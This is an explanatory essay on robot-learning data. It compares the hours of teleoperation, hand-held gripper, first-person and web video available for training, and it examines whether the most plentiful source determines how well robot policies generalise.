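# Robot training data and web video: how large the gap is, and whether the most plentiful source decides how well robots generalise

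## What is a robot trained on, and what would count as generalising?

In robot learning, engineers train a model on recordings of a task instead of programming each movement by hand. The model, called a *policy*, takes in readings from the robot's cameras and joint sensors, usually along with an instruction in words, and outputs movements. People made most of these recordings specifically to train robots, and the total is tiny compared with the amount of video posted online for other reasons. Whether the most plentiful kind of recording will decide how well robots cope with unfamiliar objects and rooms depends on what the recordings contain and what counts as coping.

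### One training example

To record training data for a household task such as putting a cup on a coaster, a person steers a robot arm through the task while a computer logs the camera images and the position of each joint many times a second. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes how a model is trained on such a recording. Software feeds the model the images and joint positions from one moment, such as when the gripper hangs just above the cup, and the model predicts the robot's next movements, for instance as joint angles. The software compares the prediction with the movements the person actually steered, adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the difference, and repeats the process with another moment. Roboticists call this behaviour cloning, the simplest form of *imitation learning*, or learning from an expert's example.

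Most current models for handling objects predict a short run of movements at once, called an *action chunk*. In the routine described in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), the model predicts the next k movements, the robot carries out the first few, and the model then predicts a new chunk from new camera images. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives the training goal as maximising log π(a | o, ℓ) across the dataset. Here o is the observation (images and joint positions), ℓ is the instruction, such as "put the cup on the coaster", a is the recorded chunk, and π(a | o, ℓ) is the probability that the policy gives to that chunk. A probability works better here than a single right answer because people pick up cups both by the handle and by the rim, and a model that averaged the two grasps would miss both.

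Copying has a weakness called covariate shift, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists among the main obstacles to trusting such policies. In the recordings, the gripper nearly always arrives well placed above the cup because a practised person put it there. If the gripper drifts two centimetres to the left when the policy is in control, the camera shows a view that the recordings hardly contain, so the next prediction gets worse and the errors compound. A policy therefore needs a little generalisation even to repeat the tasks it was trained on.

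### Why text came with its answers and video did not

Language models learn in much the same way. The software hides the rest of a passage, the model predicts it, and the software corrects the model using the difference between the prediction and the actual text. But the right answers come from a different source. A language model must produce text, so every page on the web already contained answers it could learn from. Any existing chunk of text will do, as Potter points out, and one chunk yields many examples.

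A clip of someone setting a cup on a coaster shows the outcome and perhaps the hand's movement. It doesn't contain the commands a robot would need to produce that outcome (how far to turn each joint, when to close the gripper), because the person never issued any. Roboticists call the movement that belongs with each frame the *action label*, and ordinary video has none. A robot also can't simply copy the hand, which has five fingers, because the robot may have a two-pronged gripper. This difference between a human body and a robot's in shape, reach, hands and viewpoint is called the *embodiment gap*.

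Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, conclude that robots "admit no such shortcut" as the internet gave language models. That is a little too strong if it is read as ruling out video. Software can estimate the missing movements from the images and supply them as *pseudo-labels*, and the case for human video depends entirely on how good these estimates are.

### Five sources of data

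*Teleoperation data* are recordings of a person steering a real robot, as in the example above. The action labels are exact because the robot carried out the recorded movements. But each hour of data requires a robot and an operator, and someone has to reset the scene between attempts by lifting the cup off the coaster. Operators often cannot feel what the gripper touches. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of what they record proves useful for training.

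*Hand-held gripper data* require no robot. A person holds a robot-style gripper fitted with a camera and uses it to put the cup on the coaster. Researchers often call these UMI data, after the Universal Manipulation Interface, an early device of this kind. The recording gives the gripper's path but not the joint angles an arm would need to follow it. *EgoLive* (2026) adds that such devices tend to suit one robot design and adapt badly to many-fingered hands.

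*Commissioned video* is first-person video that companies or laboratories pay people to record for training robots. The person wears a camera on the head or body and handles objects with bare hands. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports that first-person (*egocentric*) video mostly lacks action labels that a robot could execute. Some collections include estimated actions. For example, the roughly 7,800 hours of first-person recordings used for *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) include arm and finger motion that software inferred from the images and converted into motion of a robot's joints.

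*Web video* is video already online that was made for other purposes and later gathered as training data. Most of it is third-person video, filmed from a distance, so the object being handled may be partly out of frame, and the video may cut away before the action ends. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) lists examples that include YouTube tours, which one group used to teach a robot to find its way around.

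*Simulation* replaces the kitchen with a physics engine. The simulator provides exact movements and facts that no camera could capture, such as the instant the cup touches the coaster. Once someone has built the scene, running more attempts takes almost no extra work. However, the simulator only approximates real friction and contact.

Other authors draw the lines elsewhere, which causes some confusion. Ye and colleagues put first- and third-person recordings of people into one category and general web material, much of it images and text, into another. The developers of GR00T N1, NVIDIA's robot model, went further and placed web data and human video together at the base of their own pyramid, according to *HubEgo-100K* (2026). Both schemes hide the difference between video that somebody paid for and video that was already available. Paid recordings can be made to order, with the hands in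 view, but their supply depends on wages and cameras. There is far more existing video, though it wasn't filmed with robots in mind.

### From a pile of recordings to a working robot

Developers usually train a policy in two stages. *Pretraining* uses a large, mixed corpus. *Post-training* then adapts the model to one robot or one family of tasks, using a smaller and more relevant dataset. For the cup, pretraining might use data from many robots and kitchens, and post-training might use a modest number of recordings from the arm that will do the job.

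π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, shows how lopsided the mixture can be. Black and colleagues wanted an arm on a wheeled base to tidy homes, and had about 400 hours of such robots at work in real homes. In the first stage 97.6% of the training examples came from elsewhere: other robots, laboratory recordings, image captions and questions from the web. After post-training the robot cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its data. It would be a mistake to read this as a victory for the plentiful over the scarce. A share of the examples is not a share of the credit, and many of those examples were themselves robot recordings.

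Most policies also start from an earlier model. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) starts from a model pretrained on images and text, which already connects the word "coaster" with what one looks like, and learns to output movements as well. A *world-action model* (WAM) predicts future video and robot actions together, and usually starts from a video generator. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) explains one common design, in which one part of the model generates frames of the cup arriving on the coaster and another part predicts the movements that would put it there.

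The choice matters to the argument about data because a WAM has been trained on a great deal of web video before it receives any robot recordings, whereas a VLA has been trained mainly on captioned pictures. Developers hope that video teaches a model how things move. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* treats this as a hypothesis because there is a lack of clean comparisons that change only the starting model. Kadam and Parsa note that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Hydrogen, general models from late 2026, use neither design and control robot arms by planning the task and writing control code, though Google has not published the details.

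### Four things that "new" can mean

A policy is working *out-of-distribution* when it faces tasks, objects or places absent from the robot's training data, and *in-distribution* otherwise. Reports of out-of-distribution success are hard to compare because each group invents its own test conditions. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) proposes fixing a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and changing one thing at a time.

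In the cup-and-coaster example, a new object might be a wine glass instead of the cup, and a new place might be another family's kitchen. A new task might be turning the same cup upside down in the same kitchen. A new robot body means doing the same job with a different arm or gripper. Success with one kind of change is weak evidence of success with the others, and even changes of the same kind can place very different demands on the robot. Gao and colleagues separate changes that alter only the picture from changes that alter the movement. A blue tablecloth and a table ten centimetres higher could both count as a "new place", but only the higher table requires the arm to move differently.

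Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested several of these separately in *π0.7*, a later Physical Intelligence model. To test new places, they used four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. To test new tasks, they tried short jobs for which nobody had deliberately collected robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press. To test a new body, they had a large, heavy pair of arms fold shirts, although all the laundry recordings came from other robots. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced operators steering those arms through the same job for the first time. Across the experiments, familiar tasks often succeeded more than 90% of the time, while unfamiliar tasks or pairings of task and robot succeeded 60 to 80% of the time.

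The same paper acknowledges that its dataset is too large to say for certain which tasks are unseen. For instance, the dataset had no robot recordings of the air-fryer task used in testing, but similar appliances appeared in its human video and in outside datasets. This matters for an argument about plentiful data because the larger a dataset is, the fewer tasks are new to the robot. Some of what looks like better generalisation may come from this overlap.

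The opposite error is to mistake a high score under familiar conditions for competence. Two well-known VLAs scored above 90% on LIBERO, a popular simulated test. Kadam and Parsa report that both fell to 0% when researchers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. This change introduced nothing new in any of the four senses.

Different kinds of generalisation may also depend on different data. When Physical Intelligence removed sources from π0.5's training mixture one at a time, it found that recordings from other robots and environments mattered for performance in unseen homes. Web data helped mainly with unseen objects, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. A claim that a source "improves generalisation" should therefore specify what the robot generalises to, such as new homes or new objects.

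### Prediction error and success

*Success rate* is the share of attempts in which the cup ends up on the coaster. Measuring it is slow because a person must reset the scene after each run, so researchers often report *validation loss* instead, which is the model's prediction error on recordings held back from training.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared policies' errors on held-out demonstrations with their success in 930 runs on a real robot. The task was to pick up a green ball with a low-cost arm and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained several kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Because the kinds of policy used different loss formulas, Cowling compared them by the error in the movements they produced. Within each kind, policies trained on more demonstrations had lower error and succeeded more often. Across kinds, the ranking by error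 was nearly the reverse of the ranking by success. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs, and in 96% of its runs the arm never left its resting position. The held-out demonstrations could not reveal this fault because a person had moved the arm in every one.

Part of the reversal came from scoring some policies over longer stretches of movement than others. But two policies scored over equal stretches had almost equal errors (4.98 and 5.11) and success rates of 38% and 73%, so the error alone was not enough to predict how often the cup would reach the coaster. These results cover one task on one cheap arm, with very little data by industry standards, and they don't show that validation loss is worthless. For one of the policies, it predicted success well in the runs where the arm started to move.

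*Scaling laws* are fitted curves that relate a model's error or performance to the amount of data, the size of the model or the computation used for training. Researchers extend these curves to predict what a larger dataset would bring. A curve for validation loss supports a different claim from a curve for success on a robot, even when both show improvement.

Counting hours of training data leaves out how varied the data is. A thousand hours in one kitchen count the same as one hour in each of a thousand kitchens. Lin and colleagues, in work that Cowling summarises, found that success in new environments and with new objects depended far more on how many environments and objects the training data covered than on the number of demonstrations.

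The question is whether the source with the most hours decides out-of-distribution performance. Simulation is a somewhat separate case, because a simulator can run for as many hours as anyone will pay to compute, and the dispute is about recordings of the physical world. For the most plentiful source to decide performance rather than just help, further hours of it would have to keep raising success on real robots, in situations that are new in some specified way, by more than the scarcer sources can. The gain would also have to come from the hours themselves, not just from the variety that usually comes with them.

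## How much data of each kind exists?

In late 2026, the largest datasets for training robots contain about a million hours, but very few of those hours show a robot. Operators steering real robots have recorded perhaps 12,000 hours that anyone can download, and companies hold tens of thousands more. People wearing cameras have recorded well over a million hours. People upload that much video to YouTube every day or two, but only a small fraction of it shows hands doing a job from the worker's point of view.

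### Recordings of robots

Public teleoperation datasets are small. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which compares human and robot recordings as training material, lists DROID, a well-known dataset from 2024, at 350 hours. Fifty people recorded it over 12 months in 564 scenes. AgiBot World (2025) reached 2,976 hours with a fleet of 100 robots. Open X-Embodiment, which pools 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot, totals between 2,000 and 3,000 hours.

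In June 2026, the startup XDOF launched a bigger dataset, ABC-130K. The 130K in its name is the number of recorded attempts (*episodes*), whereas other developers use the number of hours in their dataset names. The dataset card lists 130,703 episodes and 3,590.7 hours, or about 99 seconds per episode, all from stations with two arms and simple grippers.

Together with three smaller releases that Ma and colleagues list (Galaxea Open-World, RoboMIND 2.0 and a dataset from two-armed robots by the MolmoAct2 project), these come to 11,000 or 12,000 hours. They put the most generous public total at about 20,000. On either count, one company can match the whole public supply. Physical Intelligence trained π0, the 2024 predecessor of π0.5, on more than 10,000 hours from its own robots, and LingBot's developers used 20,000 for their model. NVIDIA used about 23,500 hours of teleoperation for GR00T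 2, a world-action model from November 2026, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026). The training mixture also included 10,000 hours recorded with hand-held grippers.

### Recordings of people

*Ego4D*, the best-known early collection of first-person video, served computer vision research rather than robotics. The title of the 2021 paper by Grauman, Westbury and colleagues gives its size as 3,000 hours. Ma and colleagues now list it at 3,670 hours, from 931 people going about daily life in nine countries. They also list EgoScale (2026), at 20,854 hours, which pools earlier collections and adds hand movements estimated by software.

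The company Build AI recorded workers in factories instead. The card for its *Egocentric-100K* dataset lists 100,405 hours from head-mounted cameras, an average of 7.06 hours per worker. DROID's collectors also averaged seven hours each. The datasets differ in size almost entirely because 14,228 workers wore Build AI's cameras, while 50 people steered DROID's robots.

It is less clear how much of EgoSuite-Open100K is public. The data company Lightwheel designed it as 100,000 hours of first-person video with hand positions, across more than 15,000 tasks and scenes. Stephens announced in *EgoSuite-Open100K* that 10,000 hours would be released first and the other 90,000 in stages. Paxton (2026) wrote in September that the company had released all 100,000, in *Ep#102*, an introduction to a podcast interview with Lightwheel's chief executive. But the card for Lightwheel's *EgoStandard*, which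 makes up 90,000 of the hours, still lists a "planned duration". The safe figure is therefore 10,000 public hours, though the true one may be much higher.

NVIDIA has the largest collection of this kind, Human-1M. In November 2026 it released 100,000 hours and kept the other 900,000 (O’Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). The video comes with continuous tracking of the wearer's head and hands, so developers don't have to estimate the hand's path from the images alone. They still have to convert that path into movements a robot can make.

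### Video gathered from the web

Researchers had large collections of web video much earlier. HowTo100M, a 2019 collection of narrated instructional clips, contained more than 134,000 hours of video. Most of it was filmed from a third-person view, and it included long stretches of talking.

*HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) describes a corpus of a million hours of video. To build it, Deng and Zhou expanded a list of search terms, crawled video platforms and whole channels, added existing open datasets and recorded some footage themselves. More than 800,000 of the hours are first-person, according to Ma and colleagues, several of whom also work on HumanNet. It is uncertain whether outsiders can obtain the full corpus. Deng and Zhou say a public release would require a licence review and perhaps access controls, because people in the clips never expected their homes or workplaces to become training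 material.

In *ZEGO*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied a much stricter filter and published a dataset covering 39,400 hours of video. The dataset contains platform identifiers, start and end times, hand positions and descriptions, but not the video itself. Other laboratories can use it to download and cut the clips themselves, as long as the originals are still online.

| Kind | Dataset | Date | Hours | Public? | How people gathered it | Figure from |
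|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | DROID | 2024 | 350 | Yes | 50 people, 564 scenes | Ma and colleagues |
| Teleoperation | Open X-Embodiment | 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | Yes | Pool of 60 datasets | Ma and colleagues |
| Teleoperation | AgiBot World | 2025 | 2,976 | Yes | Fleet of 100 robots | Ma and colleagues |
| Teleoperation | ABC-130K | June 2026 | 3,591 | Yes, on accepting terms | Two-armed stations | XDOF |
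| Teleoperation | π0 corpus | 2024 | Over 10,000 | No | Company robots, seven platforms | Ma and colleagues |
| Teleoperation | GR00T 2 mixture | Nov 2026 | About 23,500 | Unclear | Operators steering robots | 易 |
| Hand-held gripper | GR00T 2 mixture | Nov 2026 | 10,000 | Unclear | People using robot-style grippers | 易 |
| First-person | Ego4D | 2021 | 3,670 | Yes | 931 people in daily life | Ma and colleagues |
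| First-person | EgoScale | 2026 | 20,854 | Yes | Pool of earlier collections | Ma and colleagues |
| First-person | Egocentric-100K | 2025 | 100,405 | Yes, on accepting terms | Factory workers with head cameras | Build AI |
| First-person | EgoSuite-Open100K | 2026 | 100,000 planned | At least 10,000 hours | Head cameras plus hand positions | Stephens |
| First-person | Human-1M | Nov 2026 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 hours | Cameras plus head and hand tracking | O’Shei |
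| Web-gathered | HowTo100M | 2019 | 134,472 | Yes | Narrated instructional clips | Pan and colleagues |
| Web-gathered | ZEGO | Nov 2026 | 39,400 | Index only | Filtered search results | Pan and colleagues |
| Web-gathered | HumanNet | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | Unconfirmed | Crawling, open datasets, own footage | Deng and Zhou |

### Against a year of YouTube

YouTube has for years given its upload rate as more than 500 hours of video a minute. That figure dates from about 2019, and the current one is probably higher, so any ratio built on it is good only to an order of magnitude. At 500 hours a minute, the site gains

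500 × 60 × 24 × 365 ≈ 263 million hours a year.

Every 42 seconds, people upload as many hours of video as DROID contains. They match the π0 corpus in 20 minutes and all the public teleoperation datasets in the table in less than half an hour. Uploading a million hours, the size of HumanNet or Human-1M, takes about 33 hours.

The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which collection is compared with YouTube. A year of uploads is about 26,000 times as large as the π0 corpus, about 11,000 times as large as the teleoperation data behind GR00T 2, and 263 times as large as Human-1M. The first ratio compares a robot corpus from 2024 with YouTube videos of every kind, including gaming streams and music.

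### What an hour leaves out

Adding up published totals overstates the supply, because many collections include data from others. Ma and colleagues list a pool of about 35,000 hours behind the model Being-H 0.5, roughly ten times the size of AgiBot World, but that pool includes AgiBot World itself, along with Open X-Embodiment, RoboMIND and others. Human video collections also overlap. *OpenEgo* (2025) offers 1,107 hours, all from six datasets that were already public, and HumanNet includes an unstated number of hours from open datasets. Lightwheel warns users that it supplies the same episodes in two file formats, and that the second copy doesn't count as additional hours.

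The Being-H pool also contains simulated runs, which may explain why it exceeds the 20,000 hours that Ma and colleagues give as the upper limit for public robot data. XDOF keeps simulated and real data separate. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 300 hours of simulation and 100 hours of evaluation runs alongside the real recordings in ABC-130K. Totals that mix real and simulated data will probably become more common. Developers once used simulators mainly to teach robots to walk. Docca (2026) writes in *Practice Makes Precise*, for NVIDIA, that robots now also practise aligning gears and connecting cables in simulation.

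Recorded hours also include time in which nothing happens. Ma and colleagues compared samples of about two hours from two 5,000-hour pools, one of first-person human video and one of robot recordings. The human hands moved more smoothly and spent much less time idle. However, the comparison favours human video because the researchers had chosen their 5,000 human hours from HumanNet for variety, after filtering. Raw footage from head-mounted cameras also contains idle time.

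Hours of human video also differ greatly in how much detail they record. Build AI distributes its factory footage at 456 by 256 pixels. Every clip in ZEGO has at least 1,080 lines, and a standard 1,080-line frame has about 18 times as many pixels as one of Build AI's, which could determine whether a small screw is visible. But ZEGO gives hand positions only once per second, as image coordinates without depth, whereas ABC-130K records the angle of every joint and the opening of each gripper.

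Total hours are a poor guide to variety. AgiBot World has more than eight times as many hours as DROID, but it covers 106 scenes to DROID's 564. DROID averages 37 minutes of recording per scene, and AgiBot World averages 28 hours. Someone training a robot to work in unfamiliar kitchens might well prefer DROID. AgiBot World does cover more tasks, with 217 to DROID's 84.

### How much web video shows hands at work

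The 263 million hours a year need the same scrutiny. Pan and colleagues give the most detailed account of how much video remains after filtering. They wanted continuous first-person footage of people handling things.

They began with roughly 900,000 search phrases in many languages on cooking, crafts, repairs, gardening, cleaning and assembly. The searches returned about 230 million videos, including many duplicates. Downloading them all was impractical, so software first checked between 5 and 256 preview stills from each video. It kept a video only if at least 16% of the stills showed hands that could be at work and more stills looked first-person than third-person. About 4% of the distinct videos passed, leaving 6.66 million videos totalling 2.07 million hours.

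Software then split each remaining video at each cut and dropped every shot of ten seconds or less. Two different hand detectors examined one frame per second. The software discarded the hands of anyone whose face was visible, since this is usually a presenter talking to the camera, and trimmed stretches where the hands only held something still. That left 314,529 hours, about 15% of what had passed the previews.

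Finally, the team had GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, look at a random sample of 366,554 of the surviving clips. It accepted about 90%. Most of the rejects were third-person shots with the face out of frame, and others showed people driving or characters in video games. Multiplying the three survival rates gives the overall yield:

0.04 × 0.1516 × 0.898 ≈ 0.0054, or 0.54%.

So about one hour in 185 is kept, even among videos found by searching for manual work. The published dataset is smaller than this implies, because it draws on 43,620 hours of checked clips and the team also excluded split screens, empty-handed gestures and video with a resolution below 1,080 lines.

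The 0.54% yield depends partly on the team's budget and software, so it should not be read as the share of footage that is usable. The team ran the cutting and hand-detection steps on 200 randomly chosen videos that had not been through the preview stage. Of their 117.55 hours, 10.37 (8.8%) survived, and 83 of the videos contained something worth keeping. If those 200 resemble the search results in general, the preview stage discards most of the usable footage along with the rubbish. For example, a half-hour repair video with two good minutes of soldering fails the 16% test. Discarding such videos is a sensible way to save money for anyone facing 230 million downloads, but it lowers the yield. The yield also varies with the software, since on the same 200 videos one hand detector alone found 3.07 hours and the other found 7.94. A less serious problem is that the 4% is a share of videos while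 the other two rates are shares of running time, so their product is a share of hours only if the rejected videos were about as long as the accepted ones.

If about 90% of the 314,529 candidate hours are genuine, one team using one set of searches found some 280,000 hours of first-person handwork, which is a fairly firm minimum for the usable stock. Applying the 0.54% yield to the 263 million hours uploaded each year gives about 1.4 million new usable hours a year. The usable share is surely lower among all uploads than among videos found by searching for handicrafts and repairs, which lowers the estimate, but accounting for losses at the preview stage raises it, conceivably by a factor of ten or more. Several hundred thousand to a few million hours a year seems a reasonable guess, and the evidence does not support a much narrower range.

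On that estimate, a year of YouTube holds roughly 140 times as much usable material as the π0 corpus, down from a raw ratio of 26,000. The estimate counts only first-person video of people working with their hands. If experiments show that robots can also learn from third-person video, such as a cookery programme filmed from across the counter, the usable amount will be far higher.

HumanNet's 800,000 first-person hours can be reconciled with such a low yield because Deng and Zhou were collecting a broader range of video. They accept walking, carrying and group activities as well as handwork, and their statistics include a category for the actions of game characters, which Pan and colleagues removed. The million hours also include clips that are not "robot-ready", a label Deng and Zhou use only if software can transfer the person's movement to a standard humanoid skeleton with an error below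 15 millimetres and usable tracking in more than 60% of frames.

### How the gap has moved

When Physical Intelligence presented π0 in late 2024, its 10,000 hours of robot recordings were nearly three times the size of Ego4D, then the standard large collection of first-person video. By November 2026 the balance had reversed, and NVIDIA's million hours of human recordings were more than 40 times as much as the teleoperation data that went into its own newest model.

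Nearly all of that growth in human video came in about a year. Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026* dates Build AI's first release, of 10,000 hours, to November 2025 and the 100,000-hour release to the following month. It also dates a million-hour release to April 2026, but Labellerr is a vendor recommending datasets, and the claim needs confirmation from the makers. Other large collections followed, including a 50,000-hour corpus of first-person video with hand movements and descriptions attached, which Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) presents as part of a fully open training recipe. Pan and colleagues also cite an August 2026 report from Dyna Robotics on training with up to a million hours of human video.

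Developers' training mixtures have changed just as fast. In April 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced GR00T N1.7, trained on more than 20,000 hours of first-person human video. 易 reports that NVIDIA used about 403,000 hours of such video for GR00T 2, seven months later. Human video made up 92% of the hours in that mixture, teleoperation 5% and hand-held gripper recordings 2%. Robot data also grew over the same two years, but by much less than this twentyfold increase. The largest public set went from about 3,000 hours to 3,600, and the largest disclosed company corpus from 10,000 to 23,500.

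Most of the new human video is not public. The public portion, made up of Egocentric-100K, the open tenth of Human-1M and whatever part of EgoSuite-Open100K is available, totals 210,000 to 300,000 hours. That is still around 20 times the public teleoperation data, so an academic laboratory faces the same imbalance as a large company, on a smaller scale.

The largest robot-oriented collection used to be 1/26,000 the size of YouTube's raw uploads and is now 1/263. If ZEGO's yield is roughly right, most of the remaining gap is footage with no obvious use for teaching handwork, and NVIDIA already holds about as many hours of purpose-made recordings as YouTube gains in usable first-person video in a year. The "most plentiful source" could then mean ordinary web video, measured by raw hours, or commissioned video, measured by the hours developers actually train on. The argument that abundance decides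 how well robots generalise would favour a different source in each case.

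## Why might the most plentiful data decide how well robots generalise?

The argument that the most plentiful data decides how well robots generalise rests on an analogy with language models, which became broadly capable after developers trained them on a large share of the web's text. According to Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything*, most roboticists expect that general-purpose robots will similarly need an internet-scale database of everyday tasks. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

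1. Homes and workplaces hold a long tail of objects, layouts and tasks, too many for anyone to list in advance.
2. A policy does well in situations close to its training data and badly in situations far from it.
3. Only a source that grows cheaply can cover the tail.
4. Whatever that source lacks, such as exact movements or the right body, developers can add later with a small amount of robot data.
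5. So the most plentiful source sets the limit on how well robots generalise.

Experiments could overturn any of the four premises. Even if all four are true, the conclusion does not follow, because premise 3 makes cheap growth only necessary for covering the tail, and the conclusion requires it to be sufficient. Cheap growth is sufficient only if later hours of data keep showing things that earlier hours did not, and a source can grow very fast without continuing to add new things.

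### Long tails and near matches

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, an essay sceptical of the data that working robots produce, adopts Sumedh Sontakke's description of the tail as "long and fat", meaning that a general-purpose robot faces a great many distinct problems and each comes up often enough to matter. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) counted 43,237 objects, 6,015 tasks and 9,869 scenes in their 20,854 hours of first-person video.

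The deployment essay also shows why nobody can record every possible state. Eighteen numbers describe the position of a two-armed robot on wheels, and each loose object adds six more. If each number can take ten values, a scene with N objects has 10^(18+6N) possible states, which is 10^24 for one object and 10^78 for ten. A million hours of video at ten frames a second contains only 3.6 × 10^10 frames. Covering the tail must therefore mean recording something close enough to each situation, and how close is enough depends on premise 2.

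*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, 2025) argues that a diffusion policy, which generates movements by refining random noise in steps, works much like a lookup table after training on a few demonstrations: it finds the training image most similar to the current camera image and replays the movements that went with it. Even when given pictures of cats and dogs, the policy output a sequence of movements from its training data. If this is right, a second recording of the same mug in the same place adds almost nothing, while a recording of a new mug helps with every mug that resembles it. But the paper offers this as a hypothesis about sparse data, and π0.7's success at jobs that nobody had deliberately recorded suggests that large policies can do more than replay the nearest example.

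Premise 3 is about cost. Potter cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good, accessible text, a thousand times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Robotics has no comparable stock of data, and teleoperation produces more only slowly.

Premise 4 is the most open to doubt. After pretraining on human video, Zheng and colleagues added about 50 hours of data from people and 4 hours from a robot doing matched tabletop tasks, then 20 to 100 robot demonstrations of each test task. The robot learned to unscrew bottle caps and sort cards, so a little robot data can help a robot use what it learned from human video. But before each trial, testers used a reference picture laid over the camera view to put the objects back in nearly the same positions. This made the comparison between policies fair, but it meant the trials barely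 tested whether the breadth of those 9,869 scenes carried over to the robot.

### How coverage grows with hours

The number of different words in a text keeps rising as the text gets longer, but ever more slowly. Linguists describe this with a formula known as Heaps' law,

V = K n^β,

where V is the number of distinct words so far and n is the length of the text. K sets the scale, and β, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how quickly new words dry up. The same formula can describe robot data if n is hours of recording and V is the number of distinct object-task pairs, such as "mug, wash" or "mug, hang on hook".

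The figures below are invented for illustration. The two varied sources each yield 1,000 pairs in their first 100 hours. The packing bench is a single workstation where people do the same few jobs all day.

| Hours recorded | Varied source, β = 0.5 | Varied source, β = 0.22 | One packing bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 40 pairs |
| 10,000 | 10,000 pairs | about 2,750 pairs | 40 pairs |
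| 1,000,000 | 100,000 pairs | about 7,600 pairs | 40 pairs |

With β at 0.5, a hundred times more hours yields ten times more pairs. A new pair appears every two hours when the collection reaches 10,000 hours, and every twenty hours when it reaches a million. This is the best argument for a cheap source, because somebody has to pay for all the hours between new pairs. The bench is also cheap, but it yields no new pairs after the first few days, and a million hours there would cover fewer pairs than the first afternoon of a varied collection.

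Under the formula, a larger collection also has a smaller lead in coverage than in hours. If NVIDIA's human recordings and its teleoperation data for GR00T 2 were equally varied and β were 0.5, the human recordings' lead of more than 40 to one in hours would become about 6.5 to one in coverage. A robot team could cancel that lead by choosing scenes that made K 6.5 times larger. Collectors do differ by that much, as AgiBot World's collectors recorded for about 45 times as long in each scene as DROID's did.

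The 0.22 in the table is a rough estimate from real footage. *HubEgo-100K* describes 10,124 hours of skilled work that 12,227 people recorded with phones on their heads. With the clips in random order, about 84 of the 3,709 nouns in the clips' machine-written descriptions first appear in the last tenth of the hours. Solving 0.9^β = 3,625/3,709 gives β ≈ 0.22, so a hundred times more footage would yield fewer than three times as many nouns, and ten times as many nouns would take tens of thousands of times more footage. This probably underestimates how fast object-task pairs grow, because the word "mug" covers every mug, the descriptions average only seven words, and new combinations of words keep appearing after new words stop appearing.

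Counting pairs also misses some physical differences. Ye and colleagues warn that a wide range of tasks doesn't guarantee coverage of the physical interactions a policy will face. A jar with a loose lid and one with a stuck lid count as the same pair, but they require different forces.

### Varying the places and holding the hours

In the best-known test of variety against volume, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (October 2024), Lin and colleagues trained diffusion policies for single jobs and tested them only in places, or on objects, that were missing from the training data. The two jobs they studied closely were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and setting a computer mouse on its mat, facing forwards.

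For the main experiment, people with hand-held grippers recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, using a different object in each. The team then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these environment-object pairs, using between a thirty-second and all of the demonstrations. Testers tried each policy in eight new environments, with two new objects in each, and scored each step of the task out of three. They switched between policies at random to limit bias. The whole study took more than 15,000 runs on real robots.

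Write S for the score as a share of the maximum and X for the number of environment-object pairs. The shortfall from a perfect score followed a rough power law,

1 − S ≈ bX^(−a),

with b and a as fitted constants. The same form held when only the objects or only the environments varied. It did not hold for demonstrations. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, scores stopped improving at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 for each pair. Adding objects within a room also stopped helping once there were enough rooms. By the figures that *HubEgo-100K* quotes from a related experiment, the pouring score rose from 0.14 with one environment to 0.74 with sixteen, and was 0.73 when each of the sixteen had four objects instead of one.

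Lin and colleagues then tested the recipe on two new jobs, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people spent one afternoon recording 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments per job. The resulting policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of attempts in new places with new objects.

This result weakens premise 3 as much as it supports the case for variety. At that pace, 50 people could record 6,000 such jobs, about the number of tasks in EgoScale, in about 240 afternoons. The word "only" in premise 3 is therefore too strong for short, simple jobs. But the jobs had only two or three steps, each had its own policy, and the team did not test any policy on a new task. Gaining the last few per cent also takes far more data. The fitted curve for the mouse job predicts a score of 0.99 at 1,191 pairs, 37 times as many as the team used, but the team did not test that prediction.

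The experiment also relied on an abundant source of data. The policies' vision component started from DINOv2, a model that Meta had pretrained on a very large collection of web images. The pouring policy scored 0.90 with this pretraining and 0.03 when its vision component had to learn from scratch. Data from thirty-two rooms was enough only for a model that could already interpret images. This is a small-scale example of premise 4, though with still images rather than video.

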